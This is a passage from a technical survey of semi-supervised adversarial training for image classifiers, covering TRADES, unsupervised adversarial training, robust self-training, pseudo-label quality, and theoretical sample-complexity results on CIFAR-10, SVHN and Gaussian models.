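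Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the robust error of a classifier f, which is one minus its robust accuracy, as a sum:

$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\Pr\big[f(x)\ne y\big]+\Pr\big[f(x)=y\ \text{and}\ f(x')\ne f(x)\ \text{for some}\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\big].
$$

The first term is the ordinary error on unaltered inputs. The second, called the boundary error, covers inputs that the classifier gets right but lie within ε of its decision boundary.

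The boundary error uses the label only to check that the unaltered input was classified correctly. Removing that check can only make the term larger, so

$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\Pr\big[f(x)\ne y\big]+\Pr\big[f(x')\ne f(x)\ \text{for some}\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\big].
$$

Uesato and colleagues use the same bound and call its last term the smoothness loss. This loss depends only on the inputs and the model, so a learner can estimate it from unlabeled data.

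The smoothness loss is also the larger of the two terms in practice. Uesato and colleagues cite the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which classifies 87% of unaltered images correctly but only 46% under attack at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Out of 100 images, it gets 13 wrong without an attack and another 41 wrong under attack. If the attack can also change the prediction on 8 of the 13 images that were already wrong, the smoothness loss is 49 and the bound is 62, compared with a robust error of 54. The excess comes entirely from images the model misclassifies without an attack, so it can't be larger than the ordinary error.

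Sometimes no classifier makes both terms small. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no ordinary error, but every input is within ε of a strip with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Which is better depends on how much weight robustness gets.

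### TRADES

Gradient descent can't minimise these error rates directly, because they count mistakes and therefore change in jumps. TRADES, the training method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, replaces each rate with a smooth loss.

Their theorem is for two classes. Let y be 1 or −1, let s(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and let φ be a decreasing loss with φ(0) ≥ 1, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). For any data distribution and any positive constant c,

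$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}-R^{*}_{\mathrm{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi-R_\varphi^{*}\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(s(x)\,s(x')/c\big)\Big].
$$

Here R*_nat is the lowest ordinary error any classifier could achieve, R_φ is the average of φ(y·s(x)), and R*_φ is the lowest possible value of R_φ. The function ψ converts excess smooth loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it is the identity. The last term substitutes for the smoothness loss. If some perturbation flips the sign of the score, the product s(x)s(x′) is zero or negative and φ is at least 1, so every unstable input adds at least 1 to the sum.

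The bound can be close. Its two sides differed by less than 0.007 on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, but that task is easy, with robust accuracy above 99%.

For more than two classes, the method is a heuristic modelled on this result. With the KL divergence as the smooth loss, the penalty per image is

$$
-\log p_\theta(y|x)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big).
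$$

The second term of the TRADES loss is the virtual adversarial loss with a different norm. TRADES also differs in that it lets the gradient flow through the clean prediction as well as the perturbed one, and uses a more thorough search for the perturbation.

The search again has to deal with the zero gradient at x′ = x. TRADES starts from a slightly displaced point, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 it then repeats the following ten times:

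1. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the altered image.
2. Move each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip any value that has moved more than 0.031, about 8/255, from the original.

The first of these gradients is nearly the same product Hd that virtual adversarial training computes, because the starting point is very close to x. Virtual adversarial training then moves the full distance ε along that direction. TRADES takes a short step and computes a new gradient from the actual divergence at the new point, so the quadratic approximation matters less as the search continues. Each search takes ten backpropagations instead of one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues estimate that adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

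The weight β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robust accuracy, measured here under a 20-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, a small network had 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% and 56.6%, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues.

Random noise cannot replace the search for adversarial perturbations here. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also trained a network to give stable predictions under Gaussian noise. It classified 94.6% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.15%.

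All these models used only labeled images. The paper notes that the second term needs no label, but leaves the use of unlabeled data to others.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues applied the smoothness term to unlabeled images and called the method unsupervised adversarial training. The method also uses ordinary adversarial training on labeled images with their true labels. It has three versions, which differ in the target they use for an unlabeled image u.

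With online targets, the loss is the virtual adversarial loss, stop-gradient included, but with an L∞ limit and ten PGD steps for the search.

With fixed targets, the learner first trains a separate classifier on the labelled images, without any attacks. That classifier gives each unlabeled image a pseudo-label ŷ, which never changes afterwards. The final model then minimises

$$
\max_{\|u'-u\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,u'),
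$$

which is standard adversarial training with ŷ in place of the true label. This version exploits the fact that an accurate classifier needs far fewer labels than a robust one. If the first classifier is good, the final model only has to reproduce its answers and make them stable.

The combined version sums the two losses, with a weight of 5 on the divergence. It searches for only one perturbation per image, against the pseudo-label, and uses it in both losses.

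Online and fixed targets worked about equally well with few unlabeled images. With many, fixed targets were clearly better on CIFAR-10 and about the same on SVHN, and combining them beat both. The divergence term also strongly reduced overfitting. With fixed targets alone, the model eventually resisted attacks on nearly 100% of its training images, but this figure stayed below 80% with either version that included the divergence.

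### Two ways the online loss went wrong

Uesato and colleagues found that the loss with online targets fails without the stop-gradient. When they let the gradient change the clean prediction and used no pseudo-labels, the model learned to predict a uniform distribution over the classes for every unlabeled image. Its training accuracy was high, but on test images, even unaltered ones, it did little better than guessing.

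A uniform prediction is perfectly stable, so it brings the smoothness term to zero. Even with labelled images, a large network can collapse to this solution by memorising a few thousand of them and predicting uniformly everywhere else. Either the stop-gradient or fixed pseudo-labels was enough to prevent the collapse. On labelled images, the loss worked with or without the stop-gradient, which explains why TRADES doesn't need it. Uesato and colleagues say they examined this less carefully than their main results.

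The other problem was how to search for adversarial inputs. Maximising the KL divergence directly gave worse results than attacking the model's most probable class as if it were the true label. The training loss was the KL divergence with either search method.

They suspect two causes. The first is that the gradient is zero at the starting point. The second is that a random start may make the model more confident in its answer, and following the gradient of the divergence then makes it more confident still. This second cause is the sign problem that Kim and colleagues found in virtual adversarial training, and extra steps do not fix it. In the earlier logistic example, a search around a logit of 4 that starts at 4.1 follows the increasing divergence to 5 and never finds the larger divergence at 3. An attack on the predicted class lowers the logit from any start.

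### What the stronger search and the unlabeled images were worth

To test the effect of the search, Uesato and colleagues compared their online version with virtual adversarial training. They had to adapt virtual adversarial training because its power iteration suits an L2 limit, and they were defending against L∞ attacks. Their adaptation takes a single step that changes every pixel value by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

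The experiment used 4,000 labeled and up to 32,000 unlabeled training images from CIFAR-10, and 1,000 labeled and up to 60,000 unlabeled training images from SVHN. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under a 20-step gradient attack. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the differences that Uesato and colleagues report.

| Training | CIFAR-10, L∞ radius 8/255 | SVHN, L∞ radius 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
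| Labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| One-step virtual adversarial training | about 39 | about 81.3 |
| Online targets, ten steps | about 45.4 | about 82.9 |
| Online and fixed targets combined | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| All images with true labels | 55.5 | 86.2 |

The ten-step search beat the one-step version by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.6 on SVHN. Part of this gain may come from attacking the predicted class instead of the divergence. The gain is probably smaller on SVHN because the radius there is about a third as large, so a single step gets closer to the worst perturbation. Extra rounds of power iteration made no difference to clean accuracy, so the quality of the search matters much more when the aim is to resist attack.

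Even the one-step version was far better than training without unlabeled data, particularly on SVHN, where it achieved most of the possible gain. On CIFAR-10, adding fixed targets contributed 8.7 points, more than the stronger search.

The combined method came within two points of the accuracy reached by training with every label. Uesato and colleagues say that it captured over 95% of the improvement that the missing labels would have brought, but their results give 94% on CIFAR-10 (21.6 of 23.0 points) and 91% on SVHN. The higher percentages in their text appear to be the ratio of the two final accuracies, 54.1 to 55.5, which would be high even if the unlabeled data had helped much less.

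Robust accuracy fell to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000, still well above the 32.5% from 4,000 labels alone. In a short test with L2 attacks of radius 0.435, unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 47.3% to 66.3%, compared with 70.3% with all labels. The setup for all these experiments was arguably unrealistic, because Uesato and colleagues tuned the learning-rate schedule on 10,000 labelled validation images, a practice that Oliver and colleagues had criticised a year before.

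### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, arrived independently at almost the same method and tried it with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Robust self-training has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to give every unlabeled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new model on both sets with the TRADES loss, treating pseudo-labels as labels.

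The main difference from the combined method of Uesato and colleagues is that the pseudo-label applies to the unaltered image. In the table below, p(u) is the whole predicted distribution on u, and u′ is the attacked image.

| Method | Loss on an unlabeled image | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual adversarial training | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\hat\theta}(u)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(u'))$ | One round of power iteration, L2 |
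| Online targets | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\hat\theta}(u)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(u'))$ | Ten steps against the predicted class, L∞ |
| Fixed targets | $-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid u')$ | Ten steps against the pseudo-label, L∞ |
| Combined | $-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid u')+5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\hat\theta}(u)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(u'))$ | Ten steps against the pseudo-label, L∞ |
| Robust self-training | $-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid u)+6\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta(u)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(u'))$ | Ten steps against the divergence, L∞ |

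The unlabeled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches that was also the source of CIFAR-10's images. Carmon and colleagues first removed near-copies of test images. Because most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, they trained a classifier to recognise those classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", and took the 50,000 images it was most confident about for each of the ten classes.

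They measured robust accuracy with an attack they had tuned against their own model. The attack ran 40 PGD steps from each of five random starts, at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | None | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Self-training without attacks | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0 |
| Smoothness term only on unlabeled images | 500,000 | 83.2 | 56.5 |
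| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 |

The second row shows that extra images don't improve robustness unless they are attacked during training. Robust self-training gained 7.1 points over TRADES, although the TRADES model used a slightly larger network. When Carmon and colleagues retrained TRADES on their own network, its robust accuracy peaked at 54.1% and then declined while clean accuracy kept rising. Robust accuracy did not decline this way when they trained with the unlabeled images.

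Image augmentation was not an adequate substitute for the extra data. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2% in a set-up that overfitted. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of distortions, left it almost unchanged at 47.4%. Both methods considerably improve clean accuracy.

On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues could compare pseudo-labels with true labels. Training on 73,000 labelled images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3% at an L∞ radius of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels of those images raised it only to 86.4%. The pseudo-labels were very accurate in this case, since the classifier that produced them had 96.6% test accuracy and the extra images were easier than the test set.

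On CIFAR-10, about two thirds of robust self-training's 7.1-point gain in robust accuracy over TRADES came from fewer ordinary errors. The boundary error that the attack could find, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, fell from 29.5 points for TRADES to 27.2 for robust self-training. Uesato and colleagues used all CIFAR-10 labels and 200,000 Tiny Images, and nearly all of their five-point gain under a 20-step attack came from a smaller boundary error. Their network had the same depth as the TRADES model, and its clean accuracy was 85.9%, less than a point higher. The two final models had similar robust accuracy under that attack, 62.2% and 63.1%. Their losses probably explain why the gains came from different sources, because fitting the pseudo-label on the clean image favours clean accuracy, while fitting it on the attacked image favours stability.

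### The smoothness term without pseudo-labels

The third row of the CIFAR-10 table is Carmon and colleagues' adaptation of virtual adversarial training. It uses the same ten-step search as robust self-training, so it is a stronger baseline than the one-step version that Uesato and colleagues tested. The two objectives differ only in −log p(ŷ|u), the pseudo-label loss on unaltered unlabeled images, which the adaptation omits. Omitting it lowered robust accuracy by 6.0 points and clean accuracy by 6.5 points, leaving the adaptation barely better than TRADES without any unlabeled data.

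In a second comparison, the penalty used large random noise instead of an attack. Training this way allows guarantees about the finished model. Self-training did better here too, and its lead across the two comparisons ranged from three to six points.

Carmon and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the pseudo-labels were fixed in advance using an ordinary classifier with 96% test accuracy, so they gave the model good information. The second is that a robust model never becomes that accurate, so its own current predictions are worse training targets. The second explanation also fits the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, in which fixed targets worked better than online ones. It may be weaker where labels are very scarce, because the ordinary classifier is then poor too.

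This adaptation did not collapse, even though it lets the gradient flow through the clean prediction. Adding the stop-gradient on a smaller network did not change the result. Carmon and colleagues had 50,000 labels, which presumably made it much harder for a network to fit the labelled images while giving uniform predictions on the rest.

They had expected the collapse and tried to prevent it with entropy minimisation, but this lowered robust accuracy. On the smaller network, robust accuracy was 53.6% without the entropy term, 52.9% with a weight of 0.1, 43.4% with 0.6 and 15.4% with 3. At a weight of 3, clean accuracy was only 19.1%. The same term had nearly always helped in the experiments on clean accuracy. It may do harm here because a model can avoid both the entropy and smoothness penalties by assigning every unlabeled image to the same class with complete certainty. The smoothness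 term is much stricter here than in virtual adversarial training, which would make training more likely to settle on this degenerate solution.

### How accurate the pseudo-labels have to be

Pseudo-labels help, but many of them are wrong when few images are labeled. Uesato and colleagues measured the harm from these errors by controlling the error rate. They split the CIFAR-10 training images in half and used one half only to train the classifier that supplies pseudo-labels. Of the other 20,000 images, 4,000 kept their labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels.

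In one series of experiments, they introduced label errors by replacing correct labels with random wrong ones. In the other, they varied the first classifier's training set from 500 to 20,000 images, which lowered its error rate from 48% to 7%. The second kind of error is more realistic because a weak classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs.

Robust accuracy hardly changed as the pseudo-label error rate varied between 1% and 20% for random errors, or between 7% and 23% for systematic errors. With about half of the pseudo-labels wrong, the model still beat the best method without unlabeled data, by 8.0 points for random errors and 6.3 for systematic ones. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, and each additional point of systematic error lowered its clean accuracy by 0.78 points.

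Uesato and colleagues explain this with the smoothness loss. Training on an image of a cat with the pseudo-label "dog" pushes the model toward the wrong class, but it also makes the model's predictions more consistent throughout the neighbourhood of that image. Since most errors under attack are boundary errors, the benefit of this consistency outweighs the harm from the wrong label.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and varied both the number of unlabeled images and the accuracy of their pseudo-labels. They found that better pseudo-labels substantially raised clean and robust accuracy, and that bad ones did more harm as the unlabeled set grew.

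The two findings can be reconciled. In the experiments of Zhang, Han and colleagues, a classifier trained only on the 4,000 labels got about 73% of the pseudo-labels right. Its error rate of about 27% is just beyond the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw no effect. The unlabeled set was also up to 11.5 times the size of the labeled one, compared with four times in Uesato and colleagues' experiments. A method that tolerates wrong pseudo-labels still benefits from the unlabeled data, but it could well benefit more from better labels.

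Robust co-training improves the pseudo-labels before adversarial training starts. Two networks train together on the labeled images, with a penalty for disagreeing on unlabeled ones. Without further constraint, they would gradually become the same network and stop correcting each other's errors, so each also trains on adversarial examples made against the other. This raised pseudo-label accuracy to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10, and from about 82% to about 90% on SVHN. The final models were more accurate than those from robust self-training, both on clean images and under PGD attacks of 5 and 20 steps, which are fairly weak tests.

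Carmon and colleagues studied the same issue by removing labels. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and their large unlabeled set, they exceeded the robust accuracy of the best model trained with all 50,000 labels, and with 2,000 they came within two points of it. The final model was also slightly more accurate on clean images than the classifier that supplied its pseudo-labels. These results slightly overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the classifier used to select the unlabeled images was trained on all the labels. They expect that the results would change little if that classifier were trained on fewer labels.

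More recent work on training with few labels has examined the features a model learns. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) argues that earlier methods use unlabeled images to improve robustness in general, without considering how those images could help a model learn robust features. Its method builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent related inputs similarly and unrelated ones differently. An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes a little over five minutes, which the paper describes as acceptable compared with existing methods.

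### From collected to generated images

A larger unlabeled set helps, but with diminishing returns. Carmon and colleagues got about half of the benefit of 500,000 images from 100,000. They doubted that they could find many more relevant images in Tiny Images, because each further batch would contain fewer. Uesato and colleagues ran into this limit. Their robust accuracy rose when they went from 100,000 images to 200,000 but fell at 500,000, which they attribute to images outside the ten classes. Model size was another constraint, since networks trained on the larger sets failed to resist attacks even on their own training images. Tripling the network's depth raised robust accuracy under the 20-step attack from 62.2% to 63.7%.

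Generated images removed the shortage. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture through many small denoising steps, can learn from the CIFAR-10 training images and then produce any number of similar ones. An ordinary classifier supplies the pseudo-labels, and training continues as in robust self-training. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* that one such method reached a robust accuracy of around 65% on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images and a very large network. The threat model is the usual one, L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They don't name the attack behind this figure, so its difference from the 62.5% of Carmon and colleagues is not a reliable measure of progress. The best method they found on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, had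 a higher robust accuracy and used a few hundred million generated images.

Ghosh and colleagues needed about four hours on one high-end graphics processor to generate a million images, so generating 100 million would take about 400 hours before training could start. Training also needs two to four times as many passes as adversarial training on labelled images alone.

They looked for a small subset that would work as well. They reasoned that images near the decision boundary matter most, because a small perturbation changes the prediction there. Choosing the images on which the first classifier was least confident worked poorly, which they attribute partly to the overconfidence of neural networks. The method that worked best groups the classifier's internal representations of the images into clusters and measures each representation's distances d₁ and d₂ to the two nearest cluster centres.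 It keeps the images with the smallest |d₁ − d₂|, which lie about halfway between two clusters, and adds some others so that the model doesn't overfit to the boundary.

On SVHN, training on a tenth of the generated images, chosen this way, gave about the same robust accuracy as training on the full set, in roughly a quarter of the running time. Across the experiments, the method needed between a tenth and a fifth of the unlabeled data. A variant adds d₂ − d₁ to the diffusion model's training loss so that the model generates mostly borderline images.

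Pseudo-labels are also most likely to be wrong on borderline images. FixMatch discards uncertain images for that reason, but here they are the most valuable part of the set. Selecting them worked, which suggests that the extra information about where the boundary needs smoothing outweighs the extra label errors, at least when all the true labels are available for the first classifier.

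## Why robustness can be learned from inputs without labels

Robust error can be split into an ordinary error and a smoothness loss, and the smoothness loss needs no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, prove a version of the split in which the size of the labelled set affects only the ordinary error. But their smoothness loss is an average over all possible inputs, and a learner sees only a sample. The split doesn't show how large that sample has to be, or why pseudo-labels that are often wrong still help. Theorists first answered both questions in a model simple enough to solve.

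### The two-Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, started from a network that resisted attacks on nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of test images. To find out whether too little data alone could cause such a failure, they studied two equally likely classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. An input is x = yμ + e, where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate and μ is a fixed vector of length √d in d dimensions, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

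A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x. It can learn w from n labelled examples by averaging:

$$
\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .
$$

Multiplying each input by its label flips the class −1 inputs onto the side of class 1, so ŵ equals μ plus noise that shrinks as n grows.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε does best by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight. This lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Writing Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, the two errors are

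$$
\text{clean error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad
\text{robust error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).
$$

Noise in the weights does limited harm on clean inputs because it is multiplied by random noise in the input, and most of the products cancel. An attacker, however, can choose a perturbation that exploits every noisy weight at once.

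Carmon and colleagues set σ = (n₀d)^{1/4}, so that n₀ labelled examples give a mediocre clean classifier. With ε = 0.25 and d/n₀ = 1,000,000, each entry of ŵ after n₀ examples has a signal of about 1 and noise of about 32. Without an attack, the argument of Q is about 1.0, which gives a clean error of 16%. The attack subtracts about 6.3 from that argument, so the classifier gets almost every input wrong.

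With w = μ, the argument is about 32 without an attack and at least 23 with one, so a nearly perfect robust classifier exists and the learner only lacks the data to find it. This model is easier than some real problems because any sufficiently accurate linear classifier is also robust, so clean and robust accuracy don't conflict as they do in the alternating strips of the previous section.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the shortage of data affects every learning method, including nonlinear ones. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

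$$
n\;\le\; n_0\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d}.
$$

That is practically the 50% error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

### Why poor pseudo-labels are good enough

Carmon and colleagues apply self-training to this model. They compute ŵ from n₀ labelled examples, use it to give each of m unlabeled inputs u_j a pseudo-label ŷ_j, and average again to get the final weights (1/m)Σŷ_j u_j. Their theorem gives an expected robust error of at most 0.1% if

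$$
m\;\ge\; 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\;n_0 .
$$

If every example has a label, averaging reaches the same error with 4ε²√(d/n₀)·n₀ examples. Both results require that ε < ½ and that ε²√(d/n₀) is above an unspecified constant.

The proof rests on one line of algebra. Let y_j be the true label of u_j and e_j its noise. The final weights are then

$$
\frac1m\sum_j \hat y_j u_j \;=\; \gamma\,\mu+\frac1m\sum_j\hat y_j e_j,\qquad \gamma=\frac1m\sum_j\hat y_j y_j ,
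$$

so γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. A correct pseudo-label adds μ to the sum and a wrong one subtracts it. As long as correct ones are in the majority, the signal still points along μ, and its length doesn't matter because a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights. The first classifier is wrong at most a third of the time on average, which would make γ at least 1/3. The proof leaves room for bad luck and uses 1/6, which corresponds to only 58% correct.

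The noise must also average out, even though the learner computed the pseudo-labels from the same noisy inputs. A pseudo-label depends on its input only through the component along the first classifier's weights. In the d − 1 directions perpendicular to those weights, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label, so its average shrinks as m grows. The noise in the remaining direction contributes little to the total. The final weights therefore turn towards μ, which lowers the robust error according to its formula.

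### Sample counts at a radius of 0.25

The table puts numbers into these results for ε = 0.25 and n₀ = 10.

| | d/n₀ = 10⁶ | d/n₀ = 10¹² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough with labels only | 250 n₀ labelled | 250,000 n₀ labelled |
| Enough with self-training | n₀ labelled and 18,000 n₀ unlabeled | n₀ labelled and 18 million n₀ unlabeled |
| Too few labelled examples for any supervised method | 0.5 n₀ | 260 n₀ |

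In the first column, the lower bound is below n₀, so it doesn't prove a gap. Self-training reduces the labels from 250n₀ to n₀, but both figures are upper bounds, and the theory doesn't rule out a better supervised method that is robust after n₀ labelled examples. The averaging rule, however, needs roughly 40n₀ labelled examples even to bring its robust error down to 50%, according to the error formula.

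The gap in the second column is proven. Any supervised method needs more than about 2,600 labelled examples, while self-training needs 10. But the inputs there have 10¹³ dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Even with n₀ = 1, the lower bound at this radius exceeds one example only when inputs have nearly four million dimensions or more.

The theorem describes how the amount of data needed grows with d. When n₀ and ε are fixed, the number of labels needed without unlabeled data rises roughly as √d, and self-training can meet that whole increase with unlabeled inputs. The theorem does not predict how many unlabeled photographs a real classifier needs. Replacing one labelled input can also take far fewer than the 72 unlabeled inputs suggested by the ratio of 288 to 4. In the first column, the pseudo-labels would be about 84% correct, which makes γ about 0.68 instead of 1/6, so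 about 540n₀ unlabeled inputs would replace 250n₀ labelled ones.

### Learning from a single label

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for one labelled example. They assume less noise, with σ at most d^{1/4}/32, and get a robust error of at most 1% using on the order of ε²√d unlabeled inputs. With so little noise, one label already gives an excellent first classifier, so their theorem doesn't show how much pseudo-label error the method can tolerate. The unlabeled inputs are often unnecessary. If the entries of μ are all 1 or −1 and ε = 0.25, then by the error formula the one-label classifier is itself robust until d reaches about 600 million.

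Zhai and colleagues do without pseudo-labels. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction v in which the unlabeled inputs vary most:

$$
v=\arg\max_{\|v\|_2=1}\sum_j (v\cdot u_j)^2 .
$$

The noise has variance σ² in every direction, and the distance between the classes adds d to the variance along μ, so with enough inputs v points close to μ or −μ. The boundary can therefore be learned from unlabeled inputs, and the single labelled example is needed only to choose between μ and −μ, which determines the class on each side. The theorem covers radii up to ½ and uses order d unlabeled inputs, far more than order √d, but it doesn't show that PCA needs that many.

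Later work has mostly extended the same model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves the gap for a more general family of Gaussian models, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that its estimator also closes the gap using on the order of √d extra unlabeled inputs.

However, the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the gap depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues give an example where it disappears without any unlabeled data. Each coordinate of the input is either 1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one labelled example is enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to an MNIST network gave almost the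 best robustness known at the time against changes of up to 0.1.

### Guarantees for any distribution

In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022), Attias, Hanneke and Mansour ask how many labels a learner needs when it makes no assumptions about the data distribution. They fix a set of candidate classifiers and, for each input x, a set U(x) of changed versions of x that an attacker may submit.

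The VC dimension, the usual measure of a set of classifiers' flexibility, is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Attias and colleagues use a stricter count, VC_U, in which a classifier must give the same label to everything in U(x) for each chosen point x. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the set contains every possible classifier, and an attacker can move an input by 1. The VC dimension is 100, but VC_U is only 34 because the sets U(x) of the chosen points must not overlap.

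If some candidate classifier has zero robust error, the number of labels the semi-supervised method needs grows with VC_U, and it also needs about as many unlabeled inputs as a supervised method would need labeled ones. The saving in labels can be arbitrarily large. For any n, there are sets of classifiers for which a supervised method needs at least order n labels, while the semi-supervised method needs a fixed number of labels and order n unlabeled inputs. Non-robust learning has no comparable saving in this worst-case setting. The algorithm is close to robust self-training.

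The guarantee weakens when no candidate is perfect. With a number of labels set by VC_U, Attias and colleagues guarantee only a robust error about three times that of the best candidate, and they prove that no method can always stay below about one and a half times. Getting close to the best candidate's error takes at least as many labels as their lower bound for supervised learning. If the best robust error were 35%, roughly what strong CIFAR-10 networks achieve, three times that would exceed 100%, and the guarantee would be meaningless.

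The methods behind these bounds are also too complicated to use. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) get comparable semi-supervised bounds from a simpler algorithm by relaxing the goal, comparing the learner's robust error at radius r with the best possible robust error at a slightly larger radius, (1 + t)r. In its basic supervised form, the method fits a classifier that is robust at the larger radius, then labels each test input by a majority vote of that classifier's predictions in a small ball around that input.

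### Optimism, pessimism and the minimum share of labels

Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, treat the missing labels as part of the uncertainty. Their attacker moves the whole data distribution and has a budget for the average cost of the moves, so it can change some inputs a lot and others hardly at all. In training, the budget becomes a price κ per unit of squared distance. For each possible label y of an unlabeled input u, the learner computes the loss after the most profitable move,

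$$
\phi_y(u)=\max_{u'}\big[\ell(\theta;u',y)-\kappa\|u'-u\|_2^2\big],
$$

and combines these losses over all C classes:

$$
\Omega(\theta;u)=\frac1\rho\log\Big(\frac1C\sum_y e^{\rho\,\phi_y(u)}\Big).
$$

The setting ρ controls how much the learner relies on its own guess about the label. Suppose the losses after the attack are 0.2 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog".

| ρ | Penalty | Weight on "cat" in the update | Weight on "dog" |
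| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −∞ | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| +∞ | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |

At ρ = −∞ the learner is fully optimistic and uses "cat" as a pseudo-label, while at ρ = +∞ it is fully pessimistic and uses the label with the highest loss. The pessimistic penalty is never lower than the loss for the true label, so it gives an upper bound on the true risk with any number of labels. But the bound may be useless, because with two classes and the loss −log p, the larger of the two losses is always at least 0.69, its value when both classes have probability 0.5.

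An optimistic penalty can be too low, because the label with the smallest loss may be wrong. Najafi and colleagues prove that the training loss, plus terms that shrink with more data, still bounds the true adversarial risk if the labelled share of the dataset is at least a "minimum supervision ratio". This ratio falls as ρ rises and is zero at ρ = +∞. For negative ρ, it is small only if the inputs carry a lot of information about their labels and the model can represent that relation. Otherwise it rises towards 1, and an optimistic learner needs labels for nearly every input. This happens with Grandvalet and Bengio's two clusters, where the true boundary runs through the middle of each.

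A user can't calculate the ratio, because it depends on the unknown distribution. Najafi and colleagues set ρ = −1 because deep networks were already known to work well on the datasets they used. Their networks resisted attacks better than ones trained with the supervised version of the method.

### Connected classes and the expansion argument

The minimum supervision ratio leaves open what kind of data makes optimism safe. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give a geometric answer that also covers deep networks. They call two inputs neighbours if the balls of radius r around them overlap. Their theorem about pseudo-labels has three premises:

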